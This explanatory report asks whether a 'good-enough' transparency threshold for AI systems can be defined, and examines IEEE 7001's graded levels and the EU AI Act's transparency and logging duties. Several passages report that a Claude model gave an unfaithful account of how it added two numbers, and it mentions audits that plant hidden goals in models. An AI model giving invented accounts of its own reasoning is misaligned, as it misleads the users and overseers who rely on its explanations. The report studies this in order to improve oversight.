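# Good-Enough Transparency for Complex AI Systems: Whether It Can Be Defined, and How Development Could Deliver It

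## What transparency means for an AI system, and what a threshold has to specify

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which people inside or outside the developer can find out how the developer made the system, how it works and why it gave a particular output. Writers on AI ethics cite no principle more often than transparency, but Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, see little agreement about what it means, for whom or in which contexts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, asks for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of its AI principles.

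Rules use phrases like that because nobody can fully explain how a large machine-learning model reaches its outputs. In effect they ask for good-enough transparency, which meets a stated threshold for a stated person and purpose but falls short of full understanding. A threshold consists of the level at which transparency is sufficient and the test that shows a system has reached it. Official texts usually define both poorly. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) finds that even the most detailed regulatory frameworks leave open what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions.

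### Why reading a model does not explain it

A very simple model shows what full understanding would look like. *AI in financial services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), a report for the UK's Alan Turing Institute, uses a toy credit scorer in which the score equals 200 plus half the applicant's weekly income in pounds. Anyone who reads that formula understands the model completely, including which input counts, how it turns into a score, and what income would earn a score of 600 (£800 a week).

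A neural network is also a formula, but nobody writes it by hand. It consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes a value on to the next layer. Training sets the parameters. Suppose a software firm wants a network that predicts which borrowers will default. The firm starts with random parameters and feeds in a past borrower's record, and the network returns a more or less random prediction. A training program compares that prediction with what the borrower did, works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves it a tiny step in that direction. The program repeats this with further records, millions of times. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, start with the same procedure on text, training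 the network to predict the next word.

The result is a file of numbers that predicts well. In general, no single number stands for income or for missed payments. Each parameter takes part in many unrelated calculations, and its effect depends on the input and on all the other parameters. So a person with the whole file open could check every multiplication behind a refused loan and still have no reason to give the applicant. Size makes this worse but is not the root cause. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) counts 117 million parameters in OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 and 1 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 of 2025; reading Kimi K2's parameters at one per second would take over 30,000 years. The parameters also don't link back to the training data, so the file does not show which texts lie behind an answer.

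Developers have much the same difficulty understanding a model as everyone else. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies its Claude models learn in training as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Much smaller models can also be hard to understand. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) covers a bank's fraud screen that adds up the outputs of 250 decision trees over 87 inputs. Each tree is at most six yes-or-no questions deep, which allows up to 16,000 end points in total. Anyone can follow one tree, but whether a payment is blocked depends on the sum of all of them.

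### The system's logic and the process that made it

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal workings. An explanation is an understandable account of why a system gave an output. Explanations can come from interpretability work or from experiments that don't look inside the model, such as changing the income given to a scoring model to see whether the score changes. A language model can also write an explanation on request.

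For that last kind, it matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output rather than a plausible story. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook one, carrying the 1. The sum was correct and the explanation was clear, but the explanation was unfaithful.

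Everything so far concerns what Ostmann and Dorobantu call system logic, meaning which inputs a system uses and how it turns them into outputs. They distinguish this from process information, which covers how people designed, built, tested and now run the system. System transparency is access to system logic, and process transparency is access to process information. Process documentation is the written part of process information, the records of how a developer built, tested and released a system. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, similarly distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover the governance of a system, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in one decision.

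Ostmann and Dorobantu point out that a refused loan applicant needs both kinds of information. She may want to know how income affects the score, which concerns the system's logic. She also needs to know what income the system had on file for her, which they class as process information. If a clerk dropped a zero from her income, even a perfect account of the logic will not reveal the mistake unless she also sees the figure.

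A developer can record process information, such as who chose the training data and which tests the system failed, without understanding the model. This makes it attractive to people drafting rules for opaque systems. But the applicant cannot learn from it why she received her score, however much of it she has.

### Three meanings of traceability

Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through records or computation to what produced it. People use the word for three different trails, so a vendor who promises traceability may be offering any of them.

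One form of transparency is being able to trace a system's behaviour back to its training data and design decisions. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a set of interviews with practitioners, one participant describes the need to trace from "decision to model to data". The interviewees could usually trace a failure, but attributing it to a cause was laborious and indirect. When a self-driving vehicle steers wrongly, for example, the fault may lie in the camera image, the training examples or the model's internals. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that the record has to include policy decisions, such as the safety thresholds and test scores that determined which candidate version went into production. It proposes that suppliers pass customers signed, machine-checkable claims about what went into a model, which would not expose trade secrets.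 It argues that closing the gap in traceability therefore "does not require full transparency".

That may satisfy a business customer, but it does little for a person who wants to know whether her own data went into the model. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), she would need a way to check whether a particular record was in the training set, and no current policy requires one.

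The event log covers the system in use. It records which version ran, what inputs it received, what it output, and whether staff overrode that output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes event-by-event records of this type, partly because outside investigators have tended to have little view of a company's internal processes and logs.

The remaining trail is the sequence of computations inside the model, from input to output. Sources use the term "traceability" inconsistently here. Hohensinner and colleagues include research on a model's inner circuits in their discussion of traceability, whereas *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) limits the term to reconstructing how a developer used data, and leaves the interpretation of decisions to explainability. The distinction matters in practice because the trails are largely independent.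 A bank might have a complete log of its refusals but know nothing about the data behind the model or the computation that led to any particular refusal.

### Enough for whom, and for what

A transparency threshold probably cannot be just an amount of information, because more information does not always make a system more transparent. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) reviews research suggesting that too much information impairs people's ability to spot a system's errors, and that being able to see a system is different from knowing how it works.

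Brännström and colleagues offer a better starting point by treating transparency as a relation between a system and a person in a given role. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that it can settle their legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from their rights, duties and responsibilities. In their case, a recruitment tool at a Swedish municipality, a candidate asks why she was unsuccessful, a recruiter asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. A system can fail this definition, because good presentation cannot make up for missing information. However, Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the person can understand the answer, and somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate. To fill those gaps, a usable threshold has to state who needs the information, for what purpose, what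 the test is and who judges the result.

Suppose a bank buys a neural network from a software firm to screen loan applications. The firm is the provider, which developed the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it. The network gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or above. One weekend, after an update, the system rejects several hundred people who should have passed.

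| Who | What they need to find out | Purpose | A possible test | Who might judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which entries in her record led to the refusal, and whether they are right | To correct, contest or reapply | She can spot a wrong entry; the change the bank suggests really does move the score | A complaints body or court |
| Bank | Where the system is unreliable | To know when staff should override it | Loan officers catch errors that a supervisor has planted in trial cases | The bank's own risk staff |
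| Regulator | How refusals and errors differ between groups of customers | To enforce lending and discrimination law | Examiners rerun the provider's tests and get the same figures | The regulator |
| Accident investigator | Which version ran that weekend, on which inputs | To find the cause and prevent a repeat | An outsider replays a refusal from the logs and gets the same score | Someone independent of bank and provider |

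Information that meets the need in one row does not meet the need in another. The investigator's logs and the applicant's plain-language letter would each be useless to the other reader. In fraud screening, too, regulators need tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct a blocked payment, while the analysts who review alerts need to see quickly which features of a transaction set off the system. Some information should reach one audience but not another. Regulators should be able to see the details of a fraud detector, but Ostmann and Dorobantu note that customers who learn them may learn to evade it.

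The last column is easy to neglect. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, uses a similar loan scenario. It concedes that the bank's interests may conflict with the customer's, yet assumes that the bank's explanations are truthful. That assumption is reasonable in a study about wording, but in a real dispute someone other than the bank has to check whether the explanation is truthful.

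Some survey evidence suggests that current transparency practices suit people who build AI better than people who use it. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 people who work on AI policy. They found that 53% of builders thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of users. These are impressions, and the policy group was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy, but differed in what they got. Builders also disagree among themselves. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who build systems of cooperating AI agents. Some wanted to see a system's internal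 workings for debugging, others wanted users to see clearly what a system cannot do, and others wanted audit logs.

### Four things a threshold can measure

The simplest kind of threshold counts the information a developer discloses. The international standards body ISO (2025) has published a taxonomy of such information, ISO/IEC 12792, which relates each element to different stakeholders' objectives. Disclosure is easy to verify by checking whether a document contains each item. But a bank could publish everything on a list without helping the applicant understand its decision. The OECD generally does not expect companies to disclose source code or datasets, partly because these may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

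A threshold can instead specify how accurate an explanation must be, which is a rigorous option for some questions. Ostmann and Dorobantu think that existing methods can reliably identify what change of input would have altered a result, but that they often give only an uncertain or incomplete picture of how the inputs combine. Another difficulty is unrelated to the size of the model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading reason for a poor credit score can change with the group of borrowers used for comparison, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

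Suppose a scoring rule adds 10 risk points per missed payment and half a point for each percent of the credit limit in use. An applicant with two missed payments who uses 80% of her limit has 20 + 40 = 60 points. The typical approved customer has no missed payments and uses 50%. Compared with that customer, the applicant has 20 more points for missed payments and 15 more for credit use, so missed payments are the main reason for her higher score. The average applicant has 1.5 missed payments and uses 60%. Compared with that average, she has 5 more points for missed payments and 10 more for credit use, so credit use is the main reason. Both explanations are faithful to the rule, even though it is simple. A threshold for accuracy therefore also has to specify whom the applicant is compared with, or the bank can pick whichever reason suits it.

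Another approach is to test what a person can do with the information. Naik and colleagues list some of the tasks researchers use, such as predicting a system's output, answering what-if questions or detecting errors. This is probably closest to what matters for the applicant. But the result depends on who takes the test, and a first-time borrower may fail a threshold that loan officers meet. A false explanation can also pass if it is useful. The Claude model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, for example, but anyone who followed it would get the right sum.

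Finally, a threshold can rest on an auditor's confidence. An audit is an examination of a system or its developer against stated claims or standards by someone who did not build the system. It produces assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, based on evidence that someone has checked. The applicant may learn nothing from the audit and relies on the auditor's competence and independence. The assurance also depends heavily on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals. Neither necessarily includes the developer's records.

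Nine cases follow, because no single field has tried all four kinds of threshold. IEEE 7001, a technical standard, sets graded levels of transparency for different audiences. European law requires certain systems to be "sufficiently transparent" and gives some refused customers a claim to an explanation, but others must turn that wording into tests. Attempts to trace a model's computation, and to read the reasoning it writes before answering, bear on whether an explanation can be accurate at all. In blind audits, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether auditors find it, so, unusually, the right answer is known. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, and Olmo, a language model developed in the open, shows what much fuller disclosure makes possible. Medical regulators already authorise devices that nobody can fully explain. Outside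 audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, come last because they depend most on the auditor's confidence.

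## IEEE 7001: a standard with graded levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 is a technical standard that sets out levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with a test for each level. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, authorised the project in December 2016, and the roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group. IEEE (2022) published the final text as IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explained the standard's design in *IEEE P7001*, while it was still a draft under that number. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to write a standard on transparency before.

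IEEE 7001 defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human intervention. The definition covers care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and loan-recommendation software, so it would include the bank's scoring network from the previous section. The standard also covers systems that use machine learning, and the data used to train them.

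The standard defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be "honest" (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because designers count as a source, a record of a development decision can qualify, as can something the system displays.

There are five audiences:

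- Users need to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The general public, including bystanders, should at a minimum be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker checked the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests, including where the training data came from.
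- Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened and, ideally, how the system reached its decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on all of this, and on evidence about the company, such as whether it has a certified quality-management system.

Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Every level above 0 describes a property, such as having a user manual. The assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has that property and does not have to measure transparency as a quantity.

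The working group wrote the levels to push designers, rather than to give most well-designed systems of the day a high score. Level 1 is something a good system would already have or could easily add, and each higher level is harder to provide. Some of the higher levels needed techniques still under research in 2021. So the scales largely rank features by how hard they were to build at the time, which may differ from how much they help the audience.

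### The levels for users and accident investigators

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, worded for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
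| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard form, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A care robot that brings an elderly man his medicine might stop in the hallway one day. At level 1, his daughter can look up in the manual what the robot does when something blocks its path. At level 2, she can put a virtual chair in a simulated hallway and watch how the robot responds. At level 3, the man can ask the robot why it stopped, and it tells him that a chair was in the way. At level 4, he can ask what the robot would do in a situation that hasn't happened, such as if he fell. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker may offer the simulation instead of the manual.

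Suppose the robot knocks him over. At level 1, investigators can play back a recording of the hallway. At level 2, they might also learn that at 14:03:07 the distance sensor read 40 centimetres and the wheels kept turning. Level 3 would add that the robot had decided to continue to the bedroom. Level 4 would add the reason, perhaps that its software had mistaken the man for a curtain. At level 5, the designers also supply tools that make the log easier to read. The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything from levels 1 to 3.

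This scale relies on event data recorders, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Recorders can easily miss the reasons for a system's actions. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Logging reasons requires access to the internal processes of the robot's control system, which outsiders don't normally have.

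Level 3 had a different problem in 2021, because no general logging standard for robots existed. Carmakers were better off, and IEEE (2021) has since published a standard for recorders in motor vehicles. For robots that interact with people, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft open standard covering sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the developers had by then built and tested recorders for two robots, the e-puck and MIRO. In April 2022, their research project, RoboTIPS, piloted a mock investigation of an accident involving the care robot Pepper, partly to find out what role recorder data could play.

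### A robot toy and a hospital vacuum cleaner

A developer can use the standard to score an existing system (a System Transparency Assessment) or to set the levels a planned system must reach (a System Transparency Specification). Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional example of each.

| Audience | Robot toy: levels assessed | Hospital vacuum cleaner: levels specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: manual for parents, online visual guide | 1 and 2: manual, online visual guide for operators and managers |
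| Public | 1: announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing; physical cues show where its sensors are; public information explains what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 2: toy-safety certificate, descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it | 3: safety certificate and descriptions, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2: time-stamped log | 3: log that includes high-level decisions |
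| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: ethical risk assessment available | 4: risk assessment, certified quality management, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The toy, RoboTED, is an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot and cameras for eyes that recognise faces. Before the transparency scoring, it underwent an ethical risk assessment based on BS 8611, a British standard that defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, as Robohub's *RoboTed* explains. The assessment identified risks that the child would come to believe the bear cared for them, that parents would trust it too much and that hackers would break into it. It also found that RoboTED kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. It recommended adding a recorder, and the transparency scores are based on the assumption that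 the maker did so.

The resulting level 2 for investigators provides less than it may seem to. If the bear said something that frightened a child, the log should show what the bear heard and said, but not why the chatbot chose those words. There may also be nobody to read the log. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, point out that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes. But the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, would probably investigate an accident in a British hospital.

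The vacuum cleaner comes from nextVac, a fictional maker of household robots that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits healthcare facilities, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and writes down the levels the new robot must reach. It then drafts a product specification, puts it through an ethical risk assessment, and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

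The specification must also include reasons for the levels it leaves out. Users don't need "why" and "what if" functions, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators don't need logged reasons or visualisation tools, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues count having to give explicit reasons as a benefit of writing a specification, and I think they are right in this case.

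This reasoning works for a vacuum cleaner. An investigator who knows the robot's few behaviours, and sees that it returned to its dock with 8% of its battery left, can work out why without a record of the reason. By the same reasoning, a system that learns and has a very wide range of behaviours needs the higher levels. Such systems are mostly built on neural networks, and the reasons for their behaviour are the hardest to log.

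Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing standard, but nextVac's specification mentions only that the log will record high-level decisions. On a strict reading, the company had specified a level that no maker of such a robot could yet reach.

### A scale without a sufficiency point

The standard doesn't specify how much transparency is enough. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot could comply with only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and want developers to report the level reached for each audience. Whether those levels are adequate depends on the harm that could follow if the system failed or someone compromised it, and they leave that judgment to an ethical risk assessment.

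IEEE 7001 gives no rule for getting from a risk to a level. Suppose two companies assess the same toy bear and agree that children may trust it too much. One decides that a warning in the manual is enough, which is level 1 for users. The other decides that a child must be able to ask the bear why it said something, which is level 3. Both have followed the procedure, and the scale lets them state their disagreement precisely but gives them no way to settle it.

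A regulator or a buyer could decide how much transparency is enough by naming a level. A hospital might write "level 3 for accident investigators" into a contract, and every bidder would know what to build. But Winfield and Studley stress that standards are voluntary unless regulation demands them or a contract makes them a commercial necessity. IEEE 7001 therefore provides a way to test whether a system meets a required level, but someone else has to choose that level.

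The test has its own weaknesses. A yes-or-no answer requires clear wording, and Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), who reviewed an October 2021 draft for the European Commission in *AI Watch*, thought that terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed sharper definitions. They also doubted that assessors could check the highest levels systematically, especially those that call for explanations in natural language. IEEE also intends designers and operators to use the standard to assess their own systems, so the assessor may well be the company that made the product.

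Winfield and colleagues report that the working group also debated whether a plain log is sufficient or whether the information has to come with an interpretation. An interpretation is easier to use, but a system-generated one can introduce errors or bias. A plain log avoids that problem but may explain nothing, especially when it records a neural network's arithmetic.

The group also found it hard to foresee what some audiences would want transparency for, and without knowing the purpose, it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. This is probably the most serious difficulty. A parent who wants to know whether the bear stores video and a parent who wants to know why it told a frightening story are both users, so one scale has to serve them both. To address this, the group treated IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" from which others would develop more precise standards for fields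 such as healthcare or driverless cars.

More transparency can also do harm, which is another reason why the top of the scale cannot be the target. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. An explanation from RoboTED might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Transparency can help attackers, because secrecy is often a first line of defence against them.

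### A chatbot on the user scale

In 2021, "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today's chatbots all appear to have both, since a user can ask "why did you say that?" or "what would you do if I told you I was ill?" and get a fluent answer. If RoboTED's maker connected the bear to a current language model, the bear would seem to reach levels 3 and 4 without any work on transparency.

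Level 1 has meanwhile become the hard level to meet. The maker of a robot with a few dozen behaviours can write a manual that describes how it will behave in different circumstances. A chatbot's developer can publish the rules it trained the model to follow, but cannot reliably predict what the model will do in each situation. Since the user levels are not cumulative, the chatbot could meet levels 3 and 4 without a satisfactory manual.

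It deserves those scores only if its explanations are faithful. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, and there is other evidence that models' explanations of themselves can be.

On paper, the word "honest" rules such explanations out. The drafters exclude false information as well as deceptive information, so a false explanation fails the definition even if nothing in the system was designed to mislead. The requirement that information be relevant to the causes of the behaviour also counts against these explanations. A strict assessor should therefore refuse level 3 to a chatbot that invents its reasons.

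An assessor can confirm that a manual exists by opening it and that a recorder works by playing back a recording, but to confirm that an explanation is honest, she needs to know independently what caused the behaviour. For a robot that follows written rules, she could compare its explanation with a log of which rule it applied, which is roughly what level 4 for accident investigators provides. But the standard grades transparency separately for each audience, so a system can score 3 for users without keeping any record to check its explanations against. With a chatbot, even a log of reasons may not help if the logged reasons are more text that the model wrote about itself.

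Some checks are possible from outside, and "what if" answers are easier to check than others. If a chatbot says it would tell anyone with chest pain to seek urgent help, an assessor can describe chest pain in 200 new conversations and count how often the chatbot gives that advice. If it does so in 188, its prediction was right 94% of the time, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

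"Why" answers are harder to check. Suppose a shop's chatbot refuses a refund and explains that the purchase was more than 30 days old. The assessor can repeat the conversation, changing only the purchase date to 10 days ago. If the chatbot still refuses, its explanation was at best incomplete. If it grants the refund, the explanation has passed one test. This kind of test would probably not have exposed the model's false account of how it did the addition, because the method it described and the one it used both give 95 and would usually agree on other numbers too. Anthropic's researchers found the discrepancy by looking inside the model.

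Soler Garrido and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from the technical side. IEEE 7001 sets out what transparency should achieve but not how to achieve it, and a companion document under development at ISO catalogued methods that might do so. The researchers noted that the explanations some of these methods produce may not reflect how the system reached its decision, and they thought few of the methods were ready for standardisation.

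### Use since publication

In the same review, the most detailed outside assessment of the draft, Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how fully the draft covered the requirements of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, with 1 meaning complete coverage at the right level of detail. It scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency and information to users. These are approximate expert judgements. The last score is low partly because the proposed law required specific items in a system's instructions for use, while the standard mostly concerns the explanation of behaviour. The high score for record keeping fits the rest of the evidence, since an assessor can check whether a log exists and contains the required entries.

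They recommended that European standards bodies draw on the logging provisions in particular. European standards for logging and transparency under the Act are still in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Meanwhile, European bodies have adopted ISO's taxonomy of information about AI systems as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

Researchers have mostly used IEEE 7001 as a reference. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) draws on the standard's audiences and its two procedures for a broader framework. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a resource for AI audits, cites the standard, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it. Published assessments of real products are hard to find, and both worked examples from 2021 are fictional. IEEE's own certification programme, CertifAIEd, has separate transparency criteria,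 with up to three levels, in a specification from IEEE (2022).

As of mid-2026 the standard, IEEE (2021), was still active, with no amendments or corrections. In late 2025 the working group's page listed no active projects, either for a revision or for the field-specific versions that Winfield and colleagues had hoped for. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision, so without one it would retire this standard around the end of 2031.

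## European law: "sufficiently transparent" systems and explanations for refused customers

IEEE 7001 lets a buyer or regulator choose the level of transparency. European law instead specifies what the recipient of the information must be able to do, and a system is transparent enough when they can do it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for organisations that use high-risk AI systems. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach for people refused by an automated decision when it interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

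### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education or credit scoring, and others because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The bank's loan-screening network would be in the first group.

Under Article 13 (European Commission, *Article 13*), a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Here the deployer is the bank. The type and degree of transparency must also suit the provider's and deployer's duties under the Act. The article does not set a specific level of transparency or a test for whether a system is transparent enough.

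The article is more specific about the instructions for use that the provider must also supply. These must state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it was in testing, what could make it less accurate, what risks foreseeable misuse could bring, how people can oversee it and what maintenance it needs. Several other items are qualified, including how well the system works for particular groups of people ("when appropriate") and its ability to provide information that helps explain its output ("where applicable").

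What the law requires depends largely on what it means to interpret an output. Suppose the network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.62 and the bank refuses her a loan. On a narrow reading, loan officers can interpret the score if they know that about 62 of every 100 past applicants with that score defaulted, and that the score is less reliable for people who recently became self-employed. The software firm can put both facts in the instructions without understanding how the network produces its scores. On a broad reading, the officers also need to know why this applicant scored 0.62 rather than 0.3, which the firm may be unable to tell them.

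The words "where applicable" favour the narrow reading, since they imply that some high-risk systems will be unable to explain their outputs. Article 14, on human oversight, gives some support to the broader reading. It requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to decide when to override it. An officer who knows only that a score is usually right has little basis for judging whether it is wrong in a particular case.

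Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text of Article 12, the logging rule. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The log must capture events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

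For one kind of system, remote biometric identification (such as finding a face in a crowd), the Act lists what the log must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

An inspector can check each of these, but there is no such list for the bank. Its log should probably show the weekend update after which the network wrongly rejected several hundred people, because under the Act an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance is a "substantial modification". Article 12 does not make clear whether the log must also keep each applicant's inputs, which an investigator would need to reproduce a refusal.

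Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation for the authorities before selling the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include design choices, training data and test results. The provider must therefore document that its system is sufficiently transparent, although the Act does not define "sufficiently". Separate documentation duties apply to general-purpose models.

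For most stand-alone uses, including credit scoring, no outside body examines the system before sale. The provider decides whether the system meets the requirements and must demonstrate this if a national authority asks. Independent certifiers called notified bodies may have to assess some biometric systems and many regulated products.

### Standards that are meant to supply the test

Standards are meant to help providers work out what "sufficiently transparent" means. According to *From policy to practice* (2026), a training document from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, mandatory legislation sets the goals and voluntary standards set out how to reach them.

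The European Commission asks the two bodies for a standard. A committee of experts drafts it, and national standards institutes comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other methods, but has to show that they meet the requirements.

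This works well where the goal is clear. Toy-safety law requires that toys for small children pose no choking risk, and under the standard, a toy fails if any part fits entirely inside a cylinder of a fixed size. A standard for Article 13 would need a comparable test. But Article 13 requires "sufficient" transparency, so a committee that wrote the test would also decide, in effect, how much transparency is sufficient.

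Four documents matter most here.

| Document | What it covers | Article it would support | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical requirements for logging | 12 | Final draft, spring |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, fitted to the AI Act | 12 | Public enquiry, from May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13, judging by its scope | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14, judging by its scope | Public enquiry, until October |

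According to *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), by the standards consultant Adam Leon Smith, logging has two documents because of a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN. Under it, ISO usually does the technical work once, and the European standard builds on that work and maps it to the law. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a shared way of structuring the information. In its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expected ISO/IEC 24970 to support Article 12 "at least in part".

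Part 1 of the European draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. It defines an event and sets requirements for choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and respecting privacy. It then addresses each purpose in Article 12, with separate clauses on hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. The clauses on biometric identification follow the Act's list.

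The draft also links its general logging requirements to "levels of traceability", which resemble the graded scales of IEEE 7001 and could turn "appropriate" into something an inspector can check. If a standard assigned the bank's network to a level that required a stored copy of each applicant's inputs, an inspector could ask to see them. But the draft still seems to leave much for the provider to decide. It depends on a companion standard on risk management, and for most systems it sets out how to determine which events to log instead of giving one list. Two firms that judge the risks of similar products differently could therefore keep different logs.

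The committee took some time to decide which part of the standard should cover transparency. In February 2026, according to ETUC, Part 1 still combined logging, transparency and human oversight, while Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, put transparency in Part 3 with human oversight. By August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's entry for Part 3, covered human oversight alone. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a European project that follows standards work, lists transparency as Part 2. The stated scope of that part is terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector, which makes it the likely standard for Article 13.

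### Why the duties start later than planned

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and hiring and, according to the law firm Cooley, from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

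The lawmakers' main reason was that the standards were late. Official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late too, and lawmakers feared a sharp rise in compliance costs. They also wanted to reduce the risk of "divergent interpretation" between countries, acknowledging that the Act's wording alone would not produce uniform results. They left the wording of Articles 12 and 13 unchanged.

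Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have begun at most six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not a transparency standard exists by then.

The standards may well be hard to agree on. A draft on quality management, probably an easier subject than transparency, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. Portail Qualité reports that it has since been published as a standard.

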